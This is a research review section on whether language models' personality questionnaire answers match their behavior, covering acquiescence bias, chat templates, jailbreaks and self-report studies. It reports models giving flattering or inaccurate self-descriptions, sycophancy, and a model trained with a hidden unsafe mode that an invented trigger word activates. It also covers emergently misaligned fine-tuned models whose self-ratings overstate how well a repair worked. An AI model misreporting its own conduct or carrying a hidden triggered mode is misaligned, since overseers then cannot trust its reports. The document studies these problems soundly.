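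*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a model whose second character has a known origin, because researchers trained it to have an unsafe mode that an invented word switches on. They tested the model with the scenario benchmark TRAIT. It scored low on all three Dark Triad traits without the word, but near the top of the scale with the word in its system prompt. Adding the word also lowered conscientiousness and agreeableness, raised extraversion and neuroticism, and hardly changed openness.

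Jailbroken GPT-4 moved in the same directions on all of these traits except openness, though its rise in extraversion was tiny. So the profile that Huang and colleagues took as a sign of GPT-4's intrinsic nature also appears in a mode that somebody added on purpose. The same experiment shows that ordinary answers can mislead, because the scores without the word did not reveal the unsafe mode even though it was already there.

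In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) compared modified versions of two small models. Versions with similarly high harmful compliance differed considerably in how far their inventory scores moved. If jailbreaks only revealed a persona that post-training had hidden, different jailbreaks should reveal much the same one, so at least some of the movement must come from the modification itself.

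To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a model whose hidden personality they already know. They could start with two copies of the same assistant, train one to be careless in its ordinary work while the other stays careful, and check the work to confirm the difference. They would then train both copies to give the same flattering answers on an inventory, making sure that the careless one stayed careless. Finally, they would apply the same jailbreak to both and repeat the inventory.

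With invented scores for conscientiousness, the possible results look like this:

| Copy | Ordinary answer | After a jailbreak that removes a mask | After a jailbreak that supplies a character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless at work | 4.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Careful at work | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

If a jailbreak removes a mask, the copies will answer differently from one another, because their real habits differ, but if it supplies a character, they will answer alike. GPT-4's fall from 4.7 to 3.9 is a result from only one model, so it can't show which of these the jailbreak did.

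The jailbreak could disrupt the answers in ways unrelated to safety, so researchers should also try a harmless change of the same kind, as Costa and Vicente did when they compared fine-tuning on insecure code with fine-tuning on secure code. If the harmless version also lowers conscientiousness to 3.0, the model has probably just become worse at filling in the questionnaire. The same two copies could also test whether steering a model's activations away from the assistant persona uncovers anything.

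A jailbreak that passed this test could still miss a habit left over from pretraining, which might be harder to uncover than a planted one. If the jailbreak gave both copies the same score, it would fail the test and be no use for finding out what a model is really like.

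## The case for habits tied to the question format

A careless model and a careful one may also give the same inventory answers because both have learned the same way of answering questionnaires. Post-training data include many short questions that require an answer in a fixed format, such as a letter, a yes or no, or a number from 1 to 5. A model trained on thousands of them needs some default way to answer questions that have no correct answer. "I see myself as someone who is talkative" is probably such a question for a chatbot, so if the format explanation is right, the inventory measures that default.

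That default could be acquiescence, a preference for a particular option, or always choosing the middle of the scale.

### How a habit becomes a score

Reversed items catch some of these habits, as the earlier comparison of two opposite items showed. With *F* for a respondent's average answer to a trait's forward items and *R* for the average answer to its reversed items, before any flipping, the estimates that Meyer and colleagues use on a five-point scale are:

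trait = 3 + (*F* − *R*)/2

bias = (*F* + *R*)/2 − 3

The last column below is the ordinary score on a scale with eight forward items and two reversed ones.

| Respondent (invented answers) | *F* | *R* | Trait | Bias | Ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind, no habit | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Agrees with everything | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 | 3.6 |
| Disagrees with everything | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.4 |
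| Kind, with some yes-saying | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | +0.5 | 4.3 |
| Always picks the middle | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The respondent who agrees with everything looks mildly kind on the ordinary score, and the two formulas correct this. They don't help with the last row, where someone who always picks the middle scores the same as an average person with no habit. Only their individual answers would distinguish the two.

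### Agreeing with opposite statements

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a 50-item Big Five inventory to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The models often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. The paper's "agree bias" is *F* + *R* − 6, which is twice the bias in the formula above. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two, compared with an average near zero among about a million people. GPT-4 had a larger bias than 89 percent of the people, which isn't a statistically significant difference.

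The same researchers then had the models answer a newer inventory, the BFI-2, as 100 different personas. People's answers to such an inventory fall into five clusters, one per trait, and those who agree with a trait's forward items tend to disagree with its reversed ones. None of the models reproduced this pattern, though GPT-4 partly separated forward items from reversed ones. This is weaker evidence than the agree bias, because the personas came from short descriptions such as "I love to hike", and a hundred of those may not differ along five dimensions. It is also weak evidence about the default assistant, whose answers varied too little to analyze. A 2023 workshop paper by the same four people, with Florian Dorner as first author, has the same main findings, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

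Meyer and colleagues later ran a much larger test, with 56 post-trained models and a 300-item inventory. The correlation between forward and reversed averages, which is negative in people, was positive in the models for all five traits, from 0.61 to 0.81. By the formula given earlier, response bias therefore accounts for 81 to 90 percent of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16 percent of the differences between people. Five of the models gave the same number to every item.

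The bias also makes questionnaires look more reliable than they are. Across 29 personality and risk instruments, the average correlation between items was 0.61 where nearly all items were scored in the same direction, and close to zero where half were reverse-scored. Psychologists would normally read the first figure as a sign of a coherent trait. The same inflation occurred in gambling tasks where the risky option always had the same label.

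This supports the idea that answers reflect habits, but it doesn't clearly support the idea that post-training teaches them. Some models leaned toward agreeing and others toward disagreeing, while Meyer and colleagues argue that training models to please people should push them all the same way. Different developers could teach different habits, but base models have habits too. *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) found that reversing the options changed the scores of the base model OPT-13B. The bias was also smaller in the ten proprietary models, when it should have been larger if more post-training simply meant more habit.

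### Which way the bias runs

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for yes-saying outside inventories and reported the opposite. Five post-trained models answered questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause was valid or void. Braun asked each question neutrally ("Valid" or "Void"), as a plain yes/no question, and with "Do you agree that..." and "Do you disagree that...". In English, rephrasing the neutral questions as yes/no questions increased answers on the "no" side by 31 to 203 percent. Braun concluded that the models lean toward the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

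The published counts don't support that conclusion for the "disagree" wording. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, so the number of "no" answers should be compared with the number of "valid" answers to the neutral wording. Braun compared it with the number of "void" answers. All five models answered "no" less often than they answered "valid" to the neutral wording.

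A better check treats the "agree" and "disagree" questions as a forward and a reversed item. A consistent model that says yes to one says no to the other, so exactly half of its answers to the pair should be yes. These shares come from Braun's English counts:

| Model | Yes to "Do you agree?" | Yes to "Do you disagree?" | Yes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
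| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

By this measure, four of the five models say yes too often, and GPT-4o is close to balanced. The same calculation puts all five above half in Polish, while German is mixed. This doesn't prove ordinary acquiescence, because the models may have trouble with the word "disagree". One guess is that the rise in "no" on the plain yes/no question reflects a different habit, a preference for the first option. The neutral version always named the "yes" answer first, so this preference would inflate that answer there and make the yes/no wording appear to shift answers toward "no".

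### The same content in another form

If an inventory measures a persona, models should rank in roughly the same order when the questions change form but not subject. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared two forms on 12 dimensions of chatbot behavior, including hedging, refusing and wordiness. For each dimension, models rated 20 statements from 1 to 5 and chose one of four replies in each of five scenarios. One statement about wordiness is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The replies in a scenario differed only in how strongly they showed the tendency being measured. Every model answered every item 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation.

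The 25 models' rankings on the two forms were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.067. A model that described itself as wordy was no more likely than the others to pick the wordy reply.

Yes-saying probably isn't the reason. On the statements that Contreras kept for the final questionnaire, forward and reversed items differed by at most 0.22 points, although opposite biases in different models could cancel out in such a figure. Noise is a more serious worry, because each dimension has only five scenarios and unreliable scores pull a correlation toward zero. Still, real agreement between the two forms should have produced some visible correlation across 12 dimensions. Contreras suggests that survey prompts may bring out a "survey-taking" persona. That would explain why the ratings also barely tracked how people judged the models' open-ended replies, but a persona that exists only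 in surveys is hard to tell apart from a format habit.

Smaller changes in form can also affect scores. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023) found that models' scores on the same items differed significantly across three equivalent instructions. But the survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) notes that reordering the options hardly affects results on the scenario benchmark TRAIT.

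In *Personality at Scale*, a 2024 workshop paper, Tosato, Lemay and colleagues kept the wording of the questions fixed and shuffled their order 100 times. They set the temperature to zero, so nearly all the variation came from the order. When answering as a helpful assistant, larger models gave steadier and more socially desirable answers. Showing models their earlier answers made their responses less steady when the questions came in batches, but made large models' responses steadier when the questions came one at a time. The apparent stability therefore depended partly on how the researchers gave the test, whereas a stable trait might show through in all of these arrangements.

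A model's self-ratings can also stay steady while its behavior changes. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models told to play characters with pronounced traits rated themselves almost the same at turns 6 and 18 of a conversation, while observers saw the characters fade.

In an older experiment, Romero, Fitz and Nakatsuma (*Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?*, 2024) gave GPT-3 a ten-item personality inventory in different languages and collected usable answers in nine. Agreeableness varied most between languages. On a scale from 1 to 7, it averaged 6.1 in English and German, 4.0 in French, 3.7 in Chinese and 3.2 in Spanish.

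This inventory has one forward and one reversed item per trait, so a model that gives both the same number scores exactly 4. The French result could therefore come from answering without regard to content, but the Spanish one can't, because a tendency to agree never takes a balanced score below the midpoint. Perhaps GPT-3 was imitating a different kind of speaker, or a translated item meant something slightly different. Some samples were also small, with only 28 usable questionnaires in Chinese. The experiment is better evidence against GPT-3 having one fixed character than for it having any particular answering habit.

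### Steadier without being more accurate

The steadiness of post-trained models is often the most persuasive sign that they have a character, so it matters whether training can produce steadiness without one. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on about 2,000 personal essays by writers with known Big Five profiles. They then told the models to answer a personality inventory as someone with each of the 32 possible combinations of high and low traits, using number, word and letter formats.

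Fine-tuning reduced the spread of the answers by roughly 15 to 33 percent in every format, but the models almost never reproduced a whole profile. The best fine-tuned versions got two of the 32 profiles right, compared with one expected from guessing. A model that had not yet been fine-tuned got the most right, with three.

Rajput and colleagues calculated the spread across the 32 personality types, so the lower figure, which they take as a gain in reliability, could instead mean that the fine-tuned models distinguished less between the types they were told to play. Either way, answers can become more uniform without becoming more faithful to any personality. The starting models included GPT-3.5, which was already an assistant, so the experiment shows what a round of fine-tuning can do, not what happened when these models first became assistants.

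A study of opinion surveys fills part of that gap. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) repeatedly asked models to answer the same question as the same persona. On more than half of the items, the answer never changed. Post-trained models were worse at varying their answers than their base models in every family compared, and the difference grew with each stage of post-training. Further pretraining on ordinary text did not change the difference.

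Yet the same models could still describe the spread of human answers quite accurately when asked directly, though the answers they gave no longer reflected it. Since this happened while they played other people, the assistant's character can't be the whole reason that answers vary less after post-training. A general habit of committing to one answer would explain it better.

### Does post-training only change style?

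If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, habits tied to the question format are unsurprising. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis to a 2023 paper, which held that models learn nearly all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that alignment then teaches them "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. The best-known evidence was that training on 1,000 examples could make a base model good at following instructions. Critics replied that on many tasks models keep improving with much more post-training than that.

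Vergara-Browne and colleagues try to settle the dispute by measuring how much information a model lacks. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, then ask how short that program can be if it may use the model. Their tasks were math, translation and following instructions, and for some of these a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. With a model that had only finished pretraining, the best results could require megabytes or even gigabytes, and post-training made the necessary program far shorter.

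So the hypothesis survives in a weaker form, in which much of the ability is there after pretraining but post-training does a lot to make it accessible. This supports the format reading less than the word "superficial" suggests. If post-training picks out a character that the base model can already play, as in the persona selection model, that change could also be superficial by this measure, since "Be kind, calm and curious" takes up less than 30 bytes.

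*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the simplest part of what alignment adds and found that it mostly organizes replies, for example by opening with "To find" or introducing a conclusion with "Therefore". These effects were concentrated at the start of the reply. A questionnaire answer is often a single number, so the start is the whole reply. That would make it unusually susceptible to learned openings, though the paper's printed example is a reasoning problem and ratings may not work the same way.

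### Taking away the chat template

A chat template is a set of markers for where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Post-training uses the template constantly, so if a model's habits depend on the format, removing the template should weaken those habits.

The chat template clearly makes models' creative writing less varied. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, compared the full template with a bare instruction in five post-trained models and nine tasks. The bare instruction gave more varied output in 41 of the 45 comparisons. Replacing the template's special markers with meaningless ones increased variety only a little, and even the plain words "user" and "assistant" reduced it somewhat. The layout of a conversation seems to be enough to make output less varied.

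In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) ran a test closer to self-report. Maczan asked eight base models and their post-trained versions open questions such as "What does it feel like to be you?" A judge model marked whether each reply contained a disclaimer ("I'm just an AI") or a claim to have experiences ("I feel").

| Condition | Replies with a disclaimer | Replies claiming experience |
|---|---|---|
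| Base model, plain text | 12% | 5.5% |
| Post-trained model, plain text | 36% | 15% |
| Post-trained model, chat template | 53% | 1% |

Post-training raises disclaimers by 41 points, of which 24 remain without the template, a few markers that the user never sees, and 17 appear only with it. The template reverses the effect on claims to experience, which post-training nearly triples in plain text and almost eliminates in the template. Researchers could therefore report that post-training makes models more willing or less willing to claim feelings, depending on whether they used the template.

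Maczan concludes that what models say about themselves isn't a fact about them. Defenders of the character reading can reply that without the template, nothing marks the next words as the assistant's, so the model may continue the text as someone else. That wouldn't mean it had no character when the template was present. The experiment shows that the assistant's way of describing itself depends on a cue, which is consistent with both readings.

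Other changes don't depend on the template. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models on predicting what people did in bargaining and other repeated games. When each model got its usual format, the base model won 9.7 times as often as the post-trained one. It still won 5 times as often when both got plain text, and 5.3 times as often when both got the template. Binz and colleagues found a similar result, which also held across prompt formats. Post-training evidently changes more than the response to a few markers, but these studies measure predictions about people, and results on an inventory could differ. Giving an inventory to the same models with and without the template would be a simple way to check.

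### Why scores move toward approved traits

The direction in which scores move is the hardest result to explain by format habits. Plain acquiescence can't raise agreeableness while lowering neuroticism, and neither can a fixed preference for one number. A preference for the middle would pull both scores toward 3.

GPT-4 still moved toward the approved answers when Salecha and colleagues reversed every item, though only about half as far. A habit that produces this result has to respond to what the statement means, giving high numbers for kindness and low numbers for cruelty. Contreras noticed something similar when writing items. Models uniformly disagreed with statements that asked them to admit doing something "unnecessarily", so Contreras avoided such statements in the questionnaire.

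Someone who attributes the results to question format could still propose a habit that depends on an item's content but appears only on rating scales. Such a habit would fit the results for openness, which rose on ratings and fell on scenarios, but not those for agreeableness and neuroticism, which shifted in their usual directions on Lee and colleagues' scenario items.

Applying Meyer and colleagues' two formulas to models before and after post-training could test this directly, but their study included no base models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model averages 3.4 on forward agreeableness items and 3.0 on reversed ones, which gives a trait estimate of 3.2 and a bias of 0.2. If post-training teaches yes-saying, both averages should rise, say to 4.4 and 4.0, which raises the bias to 1.2 and leaves the trait estimate at 3.2. If post-training teaches the model to present itself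 as kind, or makes it kind, the forward average should rise and the reversed one fall, say to 4.4 and 2.0, which raises the trait estimate to 4.2 and leaves the bias at 0.2.

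## Whether questionnaire answers match behavior

Researchers have to compare a model's questionnaire answers with its behavior to find out whether post-training makes it kinder or only changes how it describes itself. *Your LLM, Your Style* points out that people's Big Five scores help predict mortality, divorce and success at work. Language models' answers usually don't match their behavior, although some of the tests were almost certain to find a mismatch.

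### Personality scores and laboratory tasks

After their before-and-after comparison, Han and colleagues gave 12 post-trained models the same two questionnaires and a set of tasks adapted from psychology:

- **Risk-taking.** The model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.
- **Social bias.** The model pairs names typical of different social groups with words like "good" and "bad".
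- **Honesty.** The model answers factual questions, states its confidence, and later states it again. One score measures how well the confidence matches the model's accuracy, and another measures whether the two statements agree.
- **Sycophancy.** The model answers a moral dilemma that has no correct answer, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion. The score records whether it switches sides.

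Each pairing of trait and task had an expected direction based on research on people. For example, extraverted people tend to take more risks. In the models, only about 24 percent of the associations were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those matched the expected direction, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

Larger models showed associations in the human direction somewhat more often. The share was 43 to 50 percent for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for the largest Qwen model, which has 235 billion parameters. Only the largest Qwen model was reliably above chance. With 12 models and ordinary 95 percent intervals, the chance that at least one would pass that test by luck is about one in four.

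Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable, using three styles of prompt, and tested whether the models' scores predicted the presence of the instruction. In the result they highlight, a one-standard-deviation rise in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that the instruction was present by about 50, while the same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03. Across the three styles, the coefficients ranged from 3.6 to 4.4 for self-rated agreeableness and from −0.05 to 0.32 for sycophancy, so the instruction had at most a small effect on behavior. A prompt for strong self-regulation likewise raised self-rated self-regulation but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

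It's unclear whether an agreeable model should give way, though. The BFI's agreeableness items cover traits such as forgiveness and consideration, and a considerate adviser can still disagree about a moral dilemma. Developers who try to train sycophancy out of a kind assistant are deliberately breaking the link between agreeableness and giving way, which this task relies on.

### Replies to real questions

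Song and colleagues used a measure closer to everyday use, based on 104 real queries from chatbot logs and advice columns, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had filled in short questionnaires and rated how well each reply matched their own thinking. A reply counted as agreeable if agreeable people tended to identify with it. Song and colleagues then calculated each reply's probability under eight post-trained models, averaged the log-probabilities for each trait or value, and ranked the traits and values within each model.

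They compared these rankings with the rankings from a long and a short questionnaire for each subject. The table shows average rank correlations:

| Comparison | Ten values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Long questionnaire and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.28 | 0.11 |

For individual models, the Big Five correlations with reply probabilities ranged from −0.80 to 0.90, but a range this wide is less surprising when each ranking contains only five traits.

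Song and colleagues checked whether the replies were related to the questionnaires, because a low correlation would mean little if they weren't. They used data from four-fifths of the human participants to work out which replies went with which traits, then tested this on the rest. The remaining people identified more with the replies that matched their own questionnaire profiles, so for people, the questionnaires and replies are related.

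However, the scoring method doesn't compare a reply with the other replies to the same query. Longer replies have lower total probabilities, and some queries make every reply harder to predict. If the agreeable replies happen to be long, or to answer unusual queries, agreeableness will rank low in any model. Adjusting for length left the gap between the methods significant, but the adjustment can't remove differences between queries.

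This problem matters less when different models are compared on the same replies, as in the four pairs of base and post-trained models. Post-training raised questionnaire scores for agreeableness, benevolence and universalism in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the corresponding scores calculated from reply probabilities rose in seven and fell in five.

Post-training did change which replies the models favored. Song and colleagues compared the patterns of change across all ten values using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. The changes in reply probabilities were similar from one pair to another, averaging 0.78, but within a pair they were unrelated to the changes on the questionnaire, at −0.10. This is the most relevant result so far because it compares the same models before and after post-training. However, a general shift against long replies would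 also look similar in every pair.

Persona prompts had a similarly uneven effect. Song and colleagues told seven models to answer as a man or a woman, a younger or an older person, someone on the left or the right, or someone with or without a university education. They compared the resulting shifts in values with real differences between these groups in the European Social Survey. On the long questionnaire, the average similarity was 0.60 overall and 0.95 for people aged 20 to 39. For reply probabilities, the averages were −0.03 overall and −0.26 for that age group. The questionnaire shifts were also more than three times as large as the real differences, so the models exaggerated the differences between groups even where they got the direction right.

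### An inventory written for chatbots

The Big Five may be the wrong traits for a chatbot. To test this, Contreras wrote a questionnaire about refusing, hedging and other chatbot behavior. The answers of 25 models fell into five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The final questionnaire has 100 items. It is excellent by the usual standards, because the items in each group agree closely and the same groups appeared in both halves of the data.

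To measure behavior, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user prompts and collected five replies to each from every model. Three AI judges rated all 2,500 replies, and a panel of 151 people rated 300 of them. Reliability, in the last column, is how closely two random halves of the human ratings agree about the models.

| Tendency | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and AI judges | Reliability of human ratings |
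|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 | – |

The average correlation between questionnaire answers and behavior is 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18, which rules out even a moderate match. The mismatch is clearest for guardedness, because people and AI judges largely agreed on which models were cautious. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly above average.

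Verbosity is a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40. A measure with a reliability of 0.31 can't be expected to correlate with anything at more than about 0.56 (the square root of 0.31), so 0.40 is a large part of the possible maximum. But the confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-rated verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12). Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models.

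Using only AI judges could have made self-reports seem to match behavior more closely. For responsiveness, a broad "good assistant" factor, self-reports correlated 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely significant in a single test, but it fits the earlier concern that assistant models may share a bias when they grade one another.

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) matched the questions to the behavior even more closely. They rewrote questionnaire statements to describe habits of giving advice, such as recommending that people think before they act. They then turned each statement into situational judgment tests, which are short scenarios with two actions, one that fits the statement and one that goes against it. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip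 to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten human annotators preferred waiting, but Grok 4 recommended booking.

Taubenfeld and colleagues found that the self-reports of 25 models predicted their recommendations poorly. They compared the two only on scenarios where fewer than 70 percent of human annotators agreed, so that neither action was clearly right. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These two results can't be compared directly, because the second depends on how rash the scenario writers made the impulsive option. Comparing models with one another avoids this problem, and a model's rank on self-reports still often failed to predict its rank on recommendations.

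### Where self-reports do match

The case for inventories rests largely on *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023). The researchers tested 18 models, and each answered as 1,250 artificial respondents. They created these respondents by combining 50 short biographies, which included lines such as "I like to remodel homes", with different wordings of the instructions and the scale.

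In post-trained models, scores for each trait on two separate Big Five inventories were strongly correlated. The average correlation was 0.82 for Llama 2 Chat 70B and 0.90 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.00 for the base version of Llama 2 70B. The inventories also correlated as expected with 11 other tests of traits such as aggression and creativity. But those tests were questionnaires too, so the results show only that self-reports agree with one another, as they did in Song and colleagues' experiment.

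In a second experiment, Serapio-García and colleagues used prompts that set a trait to one of nine levels with adjectives like "extremely talkative". These prompts changed both the inventory scores and the social media posts that the models wrote. All four models tested on the posts earned the researchers' top grade. The scores and the posts were linked, but the prompt caused both, so the result doesn't show that a model's ordinary score predicts its ordinary conduct. Writing like a talkative person is also a matter of style, whereas Han and colleagues tested whether personas changed a decision. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, itself describes a style of response that can "mimic" human traits.

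A newer study from Han's group found a better match by asking narrower questions. Kocielnik and colleagues asked about intentions and attitudes toward the task, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully, instead of broad traits. In people, such intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47. The researchers tested 11 models, first with the questions and the task in the same conversation, then in separate ones. The last column of the table shows how well a model's behavior in one setting matched its behavior in the other.

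| Task | Match, same conversation | Match, separate conversations | Stability of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Big Five scores did not predict behavior in either setting. Questionnaire answers about sycophancy matched behavior only when they were still in the conversation. Honesty is the best positive result, because most of the match remained when the earlier answers were not in the conversation.

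The result for implicit bias also held, but a stronger stated intention to avoid bias went with more biased answers. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as consistent with theory, since people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. Still, anyone who used the stated intentions to choose a fair model setting would choose a more biased one.

Only two models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a reliably positive overall match between questionnaire answers and behavior in separate conversations. The match for the large Qwen model that had stood out in the earlier study fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

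The other positive results come from models that researchers have deliberately changed. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behavior, such as making risky choices or writing insecure code, without describing the behavior in the training data. The models could then describe it themselves. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains models to report what they have learned, describes this ability as unreliable without such training.

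In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether self-descriptions also follow broader changes in behavior. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then tried to reverse the effect with correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' replies were and asked the models to rate themselves. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and are averaged over the three sizes.

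| Stage | Harmfulness of replies | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.07 | near 0 |
| After wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 versions, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.79. This is much higher than any correlation in the comparisons of ordinary assistants, and the models rated themselves without having seen examples of their own behavior. However, all 15 versions were derived from just three models, and the correlation is due in large part to the large jumps that the researchers engineered.

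In the third row, correct trivia brought the self-ratings most of the way back to normal, but the replies stayed fairly harmful, mainly in the two smaller models. A developer who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the repair more successful than it was. The harmfulness score uses only the worst of ten replies to each prompt, so 0.43 overstates how harmful the replies usually were, but the same rule applied at every stage.

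Training can push behavior and self-description in opposite directions. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), fine-tuning taught a model to avoid certain ingredients when it wrote about dishes. Compliance rose from 4 to 90 percent, but when asked to list its constraints, the model named fewer of them, and its score fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. Its answers to other questions suggested that it still had some access to the rule, so the form of the question may partly explain the drop.

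### How a real trait could leave no correlation

Han and colleagues analyzed each model separately, using repeated runs with different temperatures, prompts and random seeds. That raises a problem for their main result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models rate their own kindness in three runs, and someone counts how many of ten people they help in each run:

| Model | Self-rated kindness | People helped out of ten |
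|---|---|---|
| A | 4.4, 4.5, 4.6 | 9, 8, 9 |
| B | 3.4, 3.5, 3.6 | 6, 5, 6 |

Model A rates itself as kinder and behaves more kindly, but the correlation between self-ratings and behavior within each model is exactly zero because the small differences between runs are noise. A model with a perfectly steady character would therefore score no higher in this kind of analysis than a model with no character. Few people would have expected chance variation in self-ratings to predict chance variation in behavior, and the 52 percent figure is good evidence that it doesn't.

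The persona prompts don't have this problem, since they were designed to produce large differences in self-report and did. The problem is also less serious for Kocielnik and colleagues, who worked within models too but varied the questions between opposite policies, such as careful and bold play.

Comparing different models avoids the noise problem but creates another if the models are too similar. Assume that a self-report and a behavioral measure both equal the true trait plus independent noise of the same size. Their correlation is then:

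correlation = (variance of the trait) / (variance of the trait + variance of the noise)

If people differ in a trait by a standard deviation of 0.6 and each of two measures has noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the measures correlate at 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9. If assistants differ by only 0.1, the same two measures correlate at 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2, even though they are just as accurate.

Assistants resemble each other in some respects. When human annotators in Taubenfeld and colleagues' study split evenly over a scenario, one model's repeated answers still agreed with each other more than 91 percent of the time on average. Single answers from ten models of different families agreed at least 83 percent of the time.

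Blandfort and Pawar found that only about 4 percent of the reliable variation in which academic subjects models find hard was specific to the model, compared with as much as 97 percent of the reliable variation in how they follow company policies. A failed prediction is therefore uninformative in the first case but quite damaging in the second.

Similarity between the models can't explain Contreras's result for guardedness either. The human raters saw stable differences between the models, and the models' self-reports were also stable, but the ratings and self-reports were unrelated. The 20 prompts might have missed the situations that the self-reports were about. If they didn't, the self-reports were wrong about which models are cautious.

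### Flattery, habit or poor self-knowledge

If models' questionnaire answers are self-presentation, they should describe better behavior than the models actually show, and several results fit this prediction. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models played three games that set their own payoff against the interests of others or the environment. Without a persona prompt, the models expressed more concern for others when asked about their preferences than they showed in their choices.

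The models Blandfort and Pawar tested predicted less harmful behavior and better test performance for themselves than for AI agents in general. On a measure with no good or bad direction, their predictions for the two did not differ. This pattern is hard to explain by ignorance alone.

But if every model exaggerated its virtues by the same amount, the models would stay in the same order and self-report would still correlate with behavior. For the average correlation to be near zero, as Contreras found, models would have to flatter themselves by different amounts, or their answers would have to contain little information about the particular model.

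A habit of responding to a questionnaire's format and not its content could easily produce the second result. It would also explain why questionnaires agree with each other but not with the models' replies to users. However, Vaugrante and colleagues' models changed their self-ratings after training on trivia questions, which contained no rating scales or self-descriptions. That training wouldn't change such a habit, so at least some self-reports depend on something broader that the training changed.

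The character reading could still be right if assistants have stable tendencies but describe them badly. This section includes evidence of such tendencies. People and AI judges agreed about which models were guarded, and post-training changed models' preferred replies in similar ways across model families. A model's choices in one game also helped predict its choices in another, even without information about the persona it had been given.

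Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the descriptions might be poor because models can learn from text what AI assistants are generally like, but nothing in training rewards them for keeping track of their own tendencies. The researchers gave models records of some of their past behavior and asked them to predict the rest. The models' predictions correlated with their behavior at 0.19, compared with 0.28 for predictions by a different model given the same records. Even when models saw the exact test questions, other models' predictions about themselves matched a given model's behavior better than its own predictions did (0.35 against 0.24). Newer and larger models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge.

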